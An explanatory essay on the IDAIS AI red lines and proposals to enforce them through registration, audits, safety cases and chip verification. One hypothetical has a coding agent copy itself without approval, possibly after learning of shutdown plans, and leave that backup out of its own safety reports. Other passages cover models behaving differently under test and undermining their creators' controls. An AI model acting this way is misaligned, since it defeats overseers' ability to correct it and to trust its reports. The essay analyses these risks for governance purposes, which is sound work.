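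The organisers blurred these distinctions in their announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They summarised the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". That turns the power-seeking line into a limit on capability, which is much broader, since any competent agent with an email address and a bank account can seek power. The organisers were probably fitting the list into one sentence, but officials and journalists often read the summary and skip the statement.

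### A coding agent and the five lines

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to write code. One night the agent backs itself up to a second server. Over the next few weeks, it helps train its replacement with staff approval, and it writes the reports on its own safety tests.

A backup is an exact copy, which the replication line covers. If nobody approved it, the agent has crossed the line by showing that it can copy itself without approval, even if the backup did no harm. This is the clearest answer the wording gives in the example. If an engineer had told the agent to back up everything important, that would be approval of a sort, but hardly explicit approval for the agent to copy itself. It is also debatable whether a stored file counts as a copy if nobody has started it running.

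The staff explicitly approved the training of the successor. If they also chose the data and ran the machines, they assisted, and the training itself was within the rules. But the replication line limits what the agent is able to do, so it also matters whether the agent could have trained the successor without them. Their approval is no evidence either way, and the company would have to run a separate test to find out. If the agent could have done it alone, the system is over the line even though everybody followed the procedure.

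The power-seeking line doesn't clearly forbid or permit these actions. The backup makes the agent harder to switch off, and the training gives it some influence over a system that will outlast it. Most people would call the backup undue if the agent made it just after reading an email about plans to shut it down, and routine if the agent makes one every Friday. The files could be identical in both cases, so nobody could apply the line without knowing the history.

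Nothing in the story involves weapons, but the agent could still cross the weapons line. The company would have to test how much the agent could help somebody who asked for help with weapons, and then test its successor separately. The cyberattack line is easier to apply to the backup. It wasn't an attack if the agent had permission to use the second server. Guessing a password to get in would have been an attack of a kind, although nobody lost any money. The company should still find out whether the agent could do the same to a bank.

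The signatories did not forbid AI systems from reporting on their own tests. Suppose the agent leaves the backup out of one report, and the staff conclude that it cannot copy itself. It has misled them about a red line, but only once, not "consistently". Or suppose a bug in the agent's testing code makes every report understate its abilities. The staff then misunderstand consistently, and on a literal reading the agent may have crossed the line without any deceit. The company cannot settle the matter by rereading the reports, so someone other than the agent has to repeat some of the tests.

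### The English and Chinese versions

The Chinese title, "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", gives no sign that the document proposes to forbid anything. Its word for "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security", and Tsinghua AIR's English notice, *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), calls the meeting the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue". The notice also calls BAAI the "Institute of Wisdom", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name, so the translator may not have chosen "security" carefully.

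The ambiguity could still affect how people understand the list. In English, "AI safety" suggests accidents and systems that escape control, which fits the lines on replication, power seeking and deception, while "AI security" suggests attackers, as in the lines on weapons and cyberattacks. Gu wrote on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the statement was meant to prevent misuse of the technology. That describes the weapons line fairly well but the replication line poorly, because the danger there is that no person is involved.

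The IDAIS site also prints the statement's passage on the Cold War in both languages. The English version uses "coordination" for what scientists and governments once achieved against nuclear catastrophe, and "coordinate" for what humanity needs to do again. The Chinese version uses *hezuo*, or cooperation, both times. Rivals can coordinate just to stay out of each other's way, so the Chinese wording is a little warmer. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement described the danger from AI more strongly than the English, but here both versions describe a catastrophe that might happen.

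### Are the lines too vague to apply?

A regulator could fairly complain that these lines are hard to enforce. China's red line for farmland is a number, so surveyors can measure the fields and report whether the country is above it, but nobody can measure "unduly" that way. Two honest people could disagree about whether the coding agent's backup crosses the line, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to choose the more convenient reading. The company could also loosen its reading slightly with each new model and never have to admit crossing a line.

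The signatories responded to this in the statement, writing that "we" should develop ways "to operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" of crossing them. To operationalise a line is to turn it into something people can measure, such as a set of tasks and a score that no system may reach. So the six sentences were instructions for the people who would write the tests, and the signatories did not expect a regulator to apply them as they stood. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A company that must show that its system doesn't seek power "unduly" has a reason to ask for a definition, but it would benefit from the vagueness if the regulator had to prove that a line had been crossed.

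This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on somebody writing the tests in time. "Meaningful risk" is as vague as "unduly", and people can hardly know that a system is approaching a red line until they can measure how close it is. The signatories set no deadline for the tests and didn't say who should write them. Still, precise limits would have been much harder to agree on in two days, and numbers chosen in March 2024 might have become outdated.

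### Russell's tests for a good red line

Russell was already arguing for red lines before the first dialogue. Fortune (2023) reported in September that he had proposed that governments around the world ban "unallowable behaviors" by AI systems, such as replication. In remarks reported by China Daily (2025), Russell said the reason to start with prohibitions is that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what "safe" means, but people can write down some things they definitely do not want.

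The World Economic Forum article gives three tests for a list of red lines. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be a severe and obvious wrong, and the prohibition should apply in the same way everywhere. The Beijing lines meet these tests unevenly. Replication is probably the easiest of the five to define, but it is not obviously wrong, since people routinely copy software and many companies would want a product that improved itself. Helping to build a bioweapon is obviously wrong but hard to define. Power seeking is the hardest to define. The line on cyberattacks may not apply everywhere, because several governments attack other countries' computer networks and may not agree that an AI system should never be able to do so.

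The nine limits that Russell and the other contributors discussed include self-replication, breaking into computers and advice on weapons of mass destruction. They leave out self-improvement, power seeking and deceiving developers or regulators. The contributors did not explain the omissions, and they stressed that they were not recommending every item on their list for regulation. Self-improvement and power seeking are among the hardest items on the Beijing list to define, which may be one reason they were left out. But a regulator who enforced only the clearest limits would have no rule against an AI system that hid its abilities from the people testing it.

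Russell and the other contributors also wanted red lines that are hard to comply with, so that a filter blocking certain words in a chatbot's answers would not be enough. They wanted developers to have to give high-confidence guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, because this would push them to design systems that are safe from the start instead of correcting bad tendencies afterwards. However, all nine limits apply to what AI systems do, not what they are able to do. A developer could therefore build a system able to copy itself, provided the developer could guarantee that it never would. The Beijing line would forbid that system even with a perfect guarantee, because it forbids the ability itself.

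### Zeng's alternative list

Another signatory criticized the reasons for the list more than its wording. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues accepted the statement as a first step but wrote that the five lines seem "somewhat ad hoc" and lack a theory to explain and justify them. Without a theory, it is hard to tell whether five is the right number or what to add when the technology changes.

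They divided an AI catastrophe into stages. Something triggers a failure, the AI system fails and begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity's existence. A red line can remove likely triggers, help people react quickly to a failure, or slow down the spread. From this they derived four lines of their own:

- AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight.
- It must not help anyone to take intentional action against masses of people without their consent.
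- It must not change the rules that govern infrastructure, such as power grids and the internet, unless human operators authorise it.
- It must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

These lines are no clearer than the Beijing ones, since a theory can explain why a line belongs on the list without helping anyone measure it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this and listed what they still had to define, including which decisions are "critical" enough to need human oversight and which technologies count as non-beneficial. The second looks harder to define than anything in the Beijing text, because people disagree about whether social media benefits humanity but roughly agree on what a nuclear weapon is.

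They also argued that their framework can accommodate all five Beijing lines, but some fit poorly. They matched the weapons line to their ban on independent research, but the Beijing signatories were worried about AI systems that help people design weapons, and a chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions is not doing independent research. Their line on actions against masses of people would match better, but they presented it as something the Beijing list had not addressed. Part of it is new, since the Beijing list has no line on mass surveillance and manipulation, where AI increases the power of people rather than its own.

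Their paper also gives a reason to limit what AI systems are able to do. Zeng and colleagues compared red lines with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in his science fiction that forbid robots to harm people. Asimov's laws guide a robot that is working properly, whereas they wanted red lines that would still prevent a catastrophe after an AI system's internal safeguards had failed. A promise that a system will behave well is of little use once those safeguards have failed, but a system without the ability to copy itself or attack a bank would still be unable to do either. By the same reasoning, the limit on power seeking is the weakest of the five Beijing red lines, because it does not restrict what a system is able to do.

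## How did the statement propose to enforce the red lines?

Under the statement's "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", governments would do most of the work. Each country would register its most powerful AI models and regulate them to a common standard, and countries with inadequate rules would lose access to world markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The roadmap is only a few paragraphs long, so the best guide to what the signatories intended is longer work that some of them published around the same time.

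### Registration, common rules and an audit

As a first step, the signatories wanted each country's government to "immediately" require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Oxford statement had mentioned only a capability threshold, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold would let a government learn of the run in time to object.

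According to the IDAIS statement, registration should give governments visibility into the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A register alone would not provide these levers, so the signatories presumably meant that regulators could refuse or withdraw a registration, which would effectively make it a licence. They did not repeat the Oxford demand that any system that crossed a red line be terminated immediately, so it is unclear what a government should do with such a system.

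National regulators would then adopt "globally aligned requirements". An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The auditors would examine laws and regulators, not models. They would need the trust of rival governments, which would take time to build. Countries already recognise one another's certificates for many products through international accreditation networks, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that these networks still need to expand to cover AI.

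The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These institutions would have "enforcement mechanisms" and would spread AGI's benefits broadly. The signatories did not say who would run the institutions or what the mechanisms would be. The term could cover measures as different as a published blacklist and inspections backed by the power to shut down a data centre.

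### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, one of the signatories, had already helped develop a plan much like this. Seven months before the dialogue, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries for their oversight of AI. The Beijing signatories credited nobody for their audit and market condition, but both are so close to this plan that they probably came from it.

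The plan borrows from civil aviation. A United Nations agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground airlines. National governments act on the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a non-compliant country's airlines from operating in the United States, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the agency's standards. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from a non-compliant country.

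Trager and colleagues wanted to certify countries rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. An inspector judging the safety of a frontier developer might learn things that would be valuable to a rival government. Under their plan, the developer's own government would inspect it, and foreign auditors would examine only that government. Small countries without the expertise could ask the international organisation to inspect companies for them. Foreigners would have to take more on trust, because a government that wanted to protect a favoured company could show the auditors strong laws but enforce them leniently. To guard against this, certification would depend partly on whether a country could reliably enforce its rules.

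They also suggested that the rules might require countries to license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Operators of those data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models.

Trager and colleagues left military AI out because they expected agreement on it to take longer and be harder to reach. The Beijing red lines apply to every AI system, including military ones, but the threat of losing export markets does little to deter an army, because armies don't sell products.

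### A developer in a country that failed

A hypothetical company trains language models in a mid-sized country and earns four-fifths of its revenue abroad. The country's government keeps a register of models, but international auditors find that nobody checks the entries, so the country fails the audit.

Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would stop importing the company's models, as well as goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country. A foreign carmaker that designs parts with the company's model would therefore have to replace the model or lose export sales, and it would probably switch as soon as the audit result came out. Certified countries could also refuse to sell the company AI chips, which would delay its next model. The company would still keep its domestic customers, who account for a fifth of its revenue.

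Even if the company had tested its models more carefully than any competitor, this wouldn't help, because the certificate belongs to the country. This is unfair to the company but deliberate, because it gives the company a strong reason to lobby its government for proper regulation, which companies rarely do. The company could also move to a certified country. Either way, a competent regulator would end up overseeing it.

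The penalty is much weaker against other kinds of developer. A state laboratory may not need export revenue, and a company might use its best model only for its own research. Customs officers also can't see a model used over the internet, and Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. The Beijing signatories overstated the market condition's effect when they described it as "effectively preventing development and deployment of systems that breach red lines". The condition would make breaches expensive for companies that sell abroad, but a system that copied itself out of a laboratory would not need access to a market.

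### The burden of proof

The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024, gives the fullest argument for this. Eight of its 25 authors signed the Beijing statement. The paper argues that current tests can easily miss problems and that governments may not be able to build up the expertise to find them quickly. It concludes that developers should make the case for their own systems because they know them best.

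Bengio and colleagues had in mind a safety case, which makers of aircraft and medical devices already produce. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product's risks are acceptable, and it should contain claims that someone could prove false. For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot copy itself because it has no route to outside computers, and then report what happened when a hostile team looked for one. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, hire experts to attack the argument, and hold the developer liable if a claim turned out to be false. Bengio and colleagues also noticed a political advantage. People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree to require safety cases, because a developer with a weak system could easily make one.

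The Beijing signatories suggested that developers could show that the red lines would not be crossed through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The "or" would let a regulator accept tests alone.

Because tests cannot reliably show that a system lacks a dangerous capability, Bengio and colleagues concluded that decisions based on test results need large safety margins. For instance, a developer might have to stop when its system could complete only half the steps of copying itself.

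A quantitative guarantee would express the risk as a number. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the system crosses a red line in none of them. If the tests are independent and typical of real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests.) But a popular system handles millions of requests a day, so that rate would still allow thousands of failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. The calculation does not hold if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, because the tests are then not typical of real use.

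Two months after the dialogue, Bengio, Russell and others proposed a more ambitious guarantee that would not depend on counting failures. A developer would build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and write a precise specification of the harm to avoid. Separate software would check that the system met the specification, or put a limit on the probability that it would not. Much of the difficulty would then lie in building the model, which for a chatbot would have to include the people who use it.

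Mathematical proofs are the strongest evidence of the three but apply to the fewest claims. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some safety properties of small neural networks, with 300 nodes each, that steer drones away from collisions. This was possible partly because a near-collision can be defined by distances and angles. Nobody has a formula for gaining power "unduly", and even a better theorem prover would need one to have a theorem to prove. Proofs look more promising for the software around a model. A developer might prove that a server never releases the model's weights without two people's digital signatures. That would support a claim about copying, though it would not rule out someone bribing the two people.

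Lawmakers have tended to choose empirical evaluation, but even its methods are unfinished. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 that would require audits of the largest developers twice a year. The bill would also ask a government centre to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The systems have also become harder to test. Scientists at the 2025 Shanghai dialogue wrote, according to IDAIS, that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

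### A third of the research budget

The signatories demanded that both developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Bengio and colleagues had made nearly the same demand, calling this share "comparable" to spending on AI capabilities, although a third is only half of the remaining two-thirds. Neither group explained why it chose a third, and the figure seems best read as meaning "far more than now".

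For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development, a third would be $333 million, while HongJiang Zhang's minimum of 10 to 15 per cent would be $100 million to $150 million. AI Safety in China noted that another signatory, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the dialogues' convenors, had also publicly called for a minimum share below a third.

The best recent figure for a company's safety spending comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 estimate that safety work had used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. If spending were divided in the same way as compute, the company in the example would spend $60 million on safety. To reach a third within the same budget, it would have to cut its other research by 29 per cent. Without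 those cuts, it would have to add $410 million to the budget and spend all of it on safety.

Some safety work needs many people and few chips, so a company that uses 6 per cent of its compute for safety could spend a larger share of its salaries on it. The 6 per cent figure also covers only one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators will get access to check measurements like this one. Staff numbers give a similar impression. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how the leading companies are staffed and thought the investment in safety roles looked negligible. Even if Anthropic's true share were twice its estimate, it would fall within Zhang's range and far short of the statement's figure.

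A company that wanted to comply would have to take the resources from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the choice between taking compute from paying customers and taking it from research that makes models more capable. In the model, taking it from capability research is the better choice once research uses more than 64 per cent of a company's compute. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a fixed share is the right target. If much of the progress in safety needs little compute, extra compute for safety achieves relatively little, and slowing down capability research would do more good.

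A regulator would also need a definition of safety research. Bengio and colleagues included robustness and interpretability (understanding how a model works inside). Work on either can also improve a product, so a company could get part of the way to spending a third on safety by relabelling projects it already planned.

### Ageing thresholds and openly released models

Any compute threshold goes out of date as training algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, or almost 16 times in three years. On that trend, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train in March 2024 would need about 6 × 10²³ in March 2027, and would no longer reach the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested.

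Regulators can lower the threshold, as Trager and colleagues expected, but each reduction brings in more developers, including some whose models are harmless. Experts also disagree on where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four give a figure above which training would be banned, and these run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The Beijing statement's phrase "compute or capability" is a partial answer, because a model below the compute threshold would still have to be registered if it proved capable enough, though only after it had been trained. Few governments use any numerical threshold. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, only the European Union and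 South Korea do.

Openly released models are a harder problem. The Oxford signatories had wanted registration to cover "open-source copies and derivatives", but the Beijing statement does not mention them. The omission may reflect who took part. HongJiang Zhang and Xue Lan both spoke in favour of open-source AI later that month, according to AI Safety in China. Zhang argued that openness makes models easier to check, but he also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification.

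The best defense of the Beijing scheme is that developers register training runs before release, which gives the regulator a chance to examine a model while there is still only one copy. The regulator has no such chance after the weights are released. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so people who download the weights can use and modify the model without approaching any threshold.

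### Can governments check on one another?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their AI if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. Most proposals for checking depend on chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten divided the task into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. They thought the first two were manageable, since governments could in the worst case halt chip production or cut a data centre's power. The third gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

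Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit rests on a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres. However, Koopmanschap and Barten thought that a state trying to hide a data centre might conceal one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guessed that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

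On these numbers, a low threshold would be hard to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that. A thousand H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. So a facility just big enough to need a licence under Trager's plan could train a model that also needed one, and satellites would probably not detect the facility.

Other checks could help sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined ways to verify where exported chips are, who is using them and what for, and thought all of them feasible within about a year. They designed these methods for American export controls but suggested that they could also help to monitor international agreements. More work is needed, because the export controls depend on somebody being able to check how buyers use the chips and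 detect smuggling through third countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls provide neither ability.

To know whether a model could deceive its regulators, foreign governments would need evaluation results and some assurance that the results were real, because even perfect knowledge of the world's chips would not tell them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a separate goal from locating compute and checking that nobody is using it for a large training run. A dishonest developer could give its regulator a tamer version of the model to test than the one it actually uses. The Beijing audit would be even less direct, because the auditors would be assessing a government's oversight of the developer. Koopmanschap and Barten did not explain how the United States and China could each confirm that the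 other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the case that matters most.

### Would the largest powers accept it?

An aviation authority can ban a small country's airlines with little harm at home. Failing the United States or China in an AI audit would be harder. A country that excluded American AI would lose many of the best models and its main source of AI chips, and its own companies would complain before the Americans did. The United States and China also have big markets at home, so exclusion would hurt their developers less than the mid-sized company in the example, and they might refuse the audit.

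They would also suspect one another's motives. For instance, a standard that openly released models could not meet would especially burden Chinese developers, several of whom publish their weights. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies' warnings about risk came just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. The warnings may still be right, but a Chinese trade official would have good reason to ask whether they were commercially motivated.

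Trager and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, and suggested reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They also proposed requiring every certified country to write the trade bans into its own law. Countries usually prefer to leave punishment to others, but with the bans already in law, enforcement would happen by default and a country would have to act to avoid it. They admitted that if one key market left the agreement, others might follow until little of it remained.

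Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, thought that a few major players could start by agreeing on minimum standards and use their combined markets to draw in everybody else. The participants in the Venice dialogue kept loss of market access as a possible penalty, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. But a group without the United States would have little leverage over American developers, and a group without China would look to Beijing like another set of export controls. The scheme could probably bring smaller countries into line once Washington and Beijing had agreed on the rules, but it gives neither government much reason to agree.

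## What did the later dialogues in Venice, Shanghai and London add?

The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list of red lines at future dialogues. Three dialogues have followed, each with its own statement, but participants did not add a sixth line or define a test with a passing score for any of the existing five. In Venice, they worked out a fuller procedure for enforcing the lines. In Shanghai and London, they concentrated on particular dangers, and the London statement does not use the term "red line".

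| Dialogue | Partners of the Safe AI Forum | Main worry | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Loss of control and misuse | Five named |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Loss of control and misuse, in little detail | A procedure for enforcing lines like the Beijing five |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | A call for global, verifiable lines |
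| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | People using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks | Term not used |

### Venice: a procedure for the Beijing list

The Safe AI Forum held the third dialogue with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes the focus as enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing red lines and gives the dates as 6 to 8 September. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 5 to 8 September, which is four days, but also describes a three-day event.

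The signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use the term for something, such as a lower risk of pandemics, that benefits every country whether or not that country helped pay for it. Countries tend to underfund such things because each can hope the others will pay. The signatories therefore asked governments to cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Keeping the two separate is difficult because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid also shows how capable the model is.

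To prepare for emergencies, each government would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of measures, such as model registration and "tripwires". The signatories did not define a tripwire, but it is presumably an agreed event that obliges governments to act, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment. The authorities would also report incidents and write contingency plans. The Beijing statement had left unclear what a government should do once a system crossed a red line. The Venice signatories wanted the authorities to decide this in advance, but did not suggest what the plans should contain.

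Their proposal for a "Safety Assurance Framework" is most closely connected to the Beijing list. Under the IDAIS text, developers must demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". The main addition is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be near or past a red line.

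Suppose governments set the cyberattack line at the ability to rob a mock bank without human help, and the early-warning threshold at the ability to break into a small practice network. A model that could not break into the practice network would need only limited testing. If a model succeeded, its developer would have to submit a safety case, and independent experts might have to approve the case before the developer could train the model further or release it. Monitoring would continue after release, and software could check that the assumptions of the safety case still held. If the case relied on the model having no internet connection and somebody gave it one, the software would shut the model down.

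The Beijing wording would have let a regulator accept tests alone, but the Venice signatories asked for more. They wrote that tests give only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. They wanted a "quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". This brought back a problem from Oxford, because they also wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. Their wording is weaker on the strictest measure, since states "should" require tests and independent audits but only "could" require experts to approve the safety case.

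The third proposal was for independent research on verification, meaning ways to check whether developers and governments are telling the truth about safety. The signatories mentioned audits, software audit trails and special mechanisms on AI chips as possible methods. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for the research through global funds, which should grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The Venice statement does not include the earlier demand for a third of developers' own research budgets.

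Futurism found the Venice statement strong on what to do about the risks but relatively vague on what they were. This is fair if one reads the statement by itself, since the signatories mentioned loss of control and malicious use only briefly and relied on the Beijing list for the details. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, reprints the statement with a note explaining the Beijing lines. The note repeats the organisers' loose summary, so Noema's readers got a stricter line on power seeking than the scientists had signed.

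In FAR.AI's announcement, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when making policy. Zhang did not name any of these policies.

### Shanghai: systems that deceive their makers

The fourth dialogue, from 22 to 25 July 2025, was mostly about deception. The signatories emphasised that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Propensity here means that a system sometimes does this without being asked. According to IDAIS, the signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies. At the time, most such evidence came from experiments in which researchers put a model in an invented situation, so it was better evidence of what models could do than of how often they did it in ordinary use.

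Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identified the same sentence as the main change, because the earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. It described much of the rest as echoing those statements. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, had signed the Shanghai statement, so this judgement was not independent, but he had no obvious reason to play down the statement's novelty. In another passage that Concordia AI quotes, the signatories wrote that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control", but they did not claim that any had already escaped.

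The signatories asked for three things. Developers would have to evaluate their most advanced models, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. Researchers would work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections to finished ones. Governments would establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "verifiable" addresses a weakness of the Beijing list, since the United States and China could hardly check each other's compliance with a ban on gaining power "unduly".

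IDAIS describes the new red lines as limits on actions, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". If the Shanghai signatories meant to limit only actions, they relaxed the Beijing list, which also limited abilities. They may have done so because any model clever enough to understand its testers can probably mislead them, and a ban on that ability might soon cover every leading model.

In March 2024, the Beijing signatories wanted tests for the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signatories believed that some systems were already undermining human control, and they were still asking for verifiable red lines. Others had begun this work outside the dialogues. That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the co-hosts, published a framework written with Concordia AI that set out its own red lines and early-warning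 indicators.

As in Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and IDAIS again does not name the officials. According to Concordia AI, Geoffrey Hinton also met two officials outside the dialogue around that time: Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the party's 24-person Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts do not reveal which risks they discussed. Concordia AI also thought this was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, Hinton must have taken part in the Beijing dialogue remotely, or only signed its statement.

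### London: attacks by people using AI

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the dialogue's full declaration in English and Chinese. The four convenors, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed it along with many other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

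After Shanghai's focus on AI systems that work against people, the London dialogue dealt with people who use AI to harm others. The signatories argued that AI lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm anyone can cause. They considered cyberattacks more urgent than biological attacks because some frontier systems could already carry out operations that used to take specialists weeks. They expected biological attacks to follow the same pattern more slowly, and thought AI agents made both dangers worse by increasing the speed and scale of possible attacks.

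Their most striking claim was that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. They did not specify which capabilities, so the forecast will be hard to score. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether a criminal gang shutting down one hospital would count. Two months later, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a more specific prediction. They expected the public to have attack capabilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak within twelve months (Quartz, 2026). The two forecasts may not be independent, because both are based on the same recent models.

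For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments to:

- strengthen critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, against attack
- develop their own capacity to test what frontier systems can do
- agree with developers on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises
- share information about threats with industry and with other leading AI countries
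- pay for long-term repairs, such as replacing old systems and rewriting code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

Developers would let trusted defenders use a new model early, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers would also check the identity of people who wanted access to the most dangerous models.

The biological priorities follow similar reasoning. Only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until wider defences improved. Companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order would have to screen orders under internationally coordinated rules. Governments would supervise risky models in tiers, as they do laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and would get early access to test them, because the signatories did not want developers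 to make the most important judgements alone.

Unlike the Beijing signatories, they also addressed openly released models, and thought testing and delay were particularly important before such a release. For biology, they recommended removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. They admitted that this would not be a lasting solution by itself, but thought it might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers developed better safeguards.

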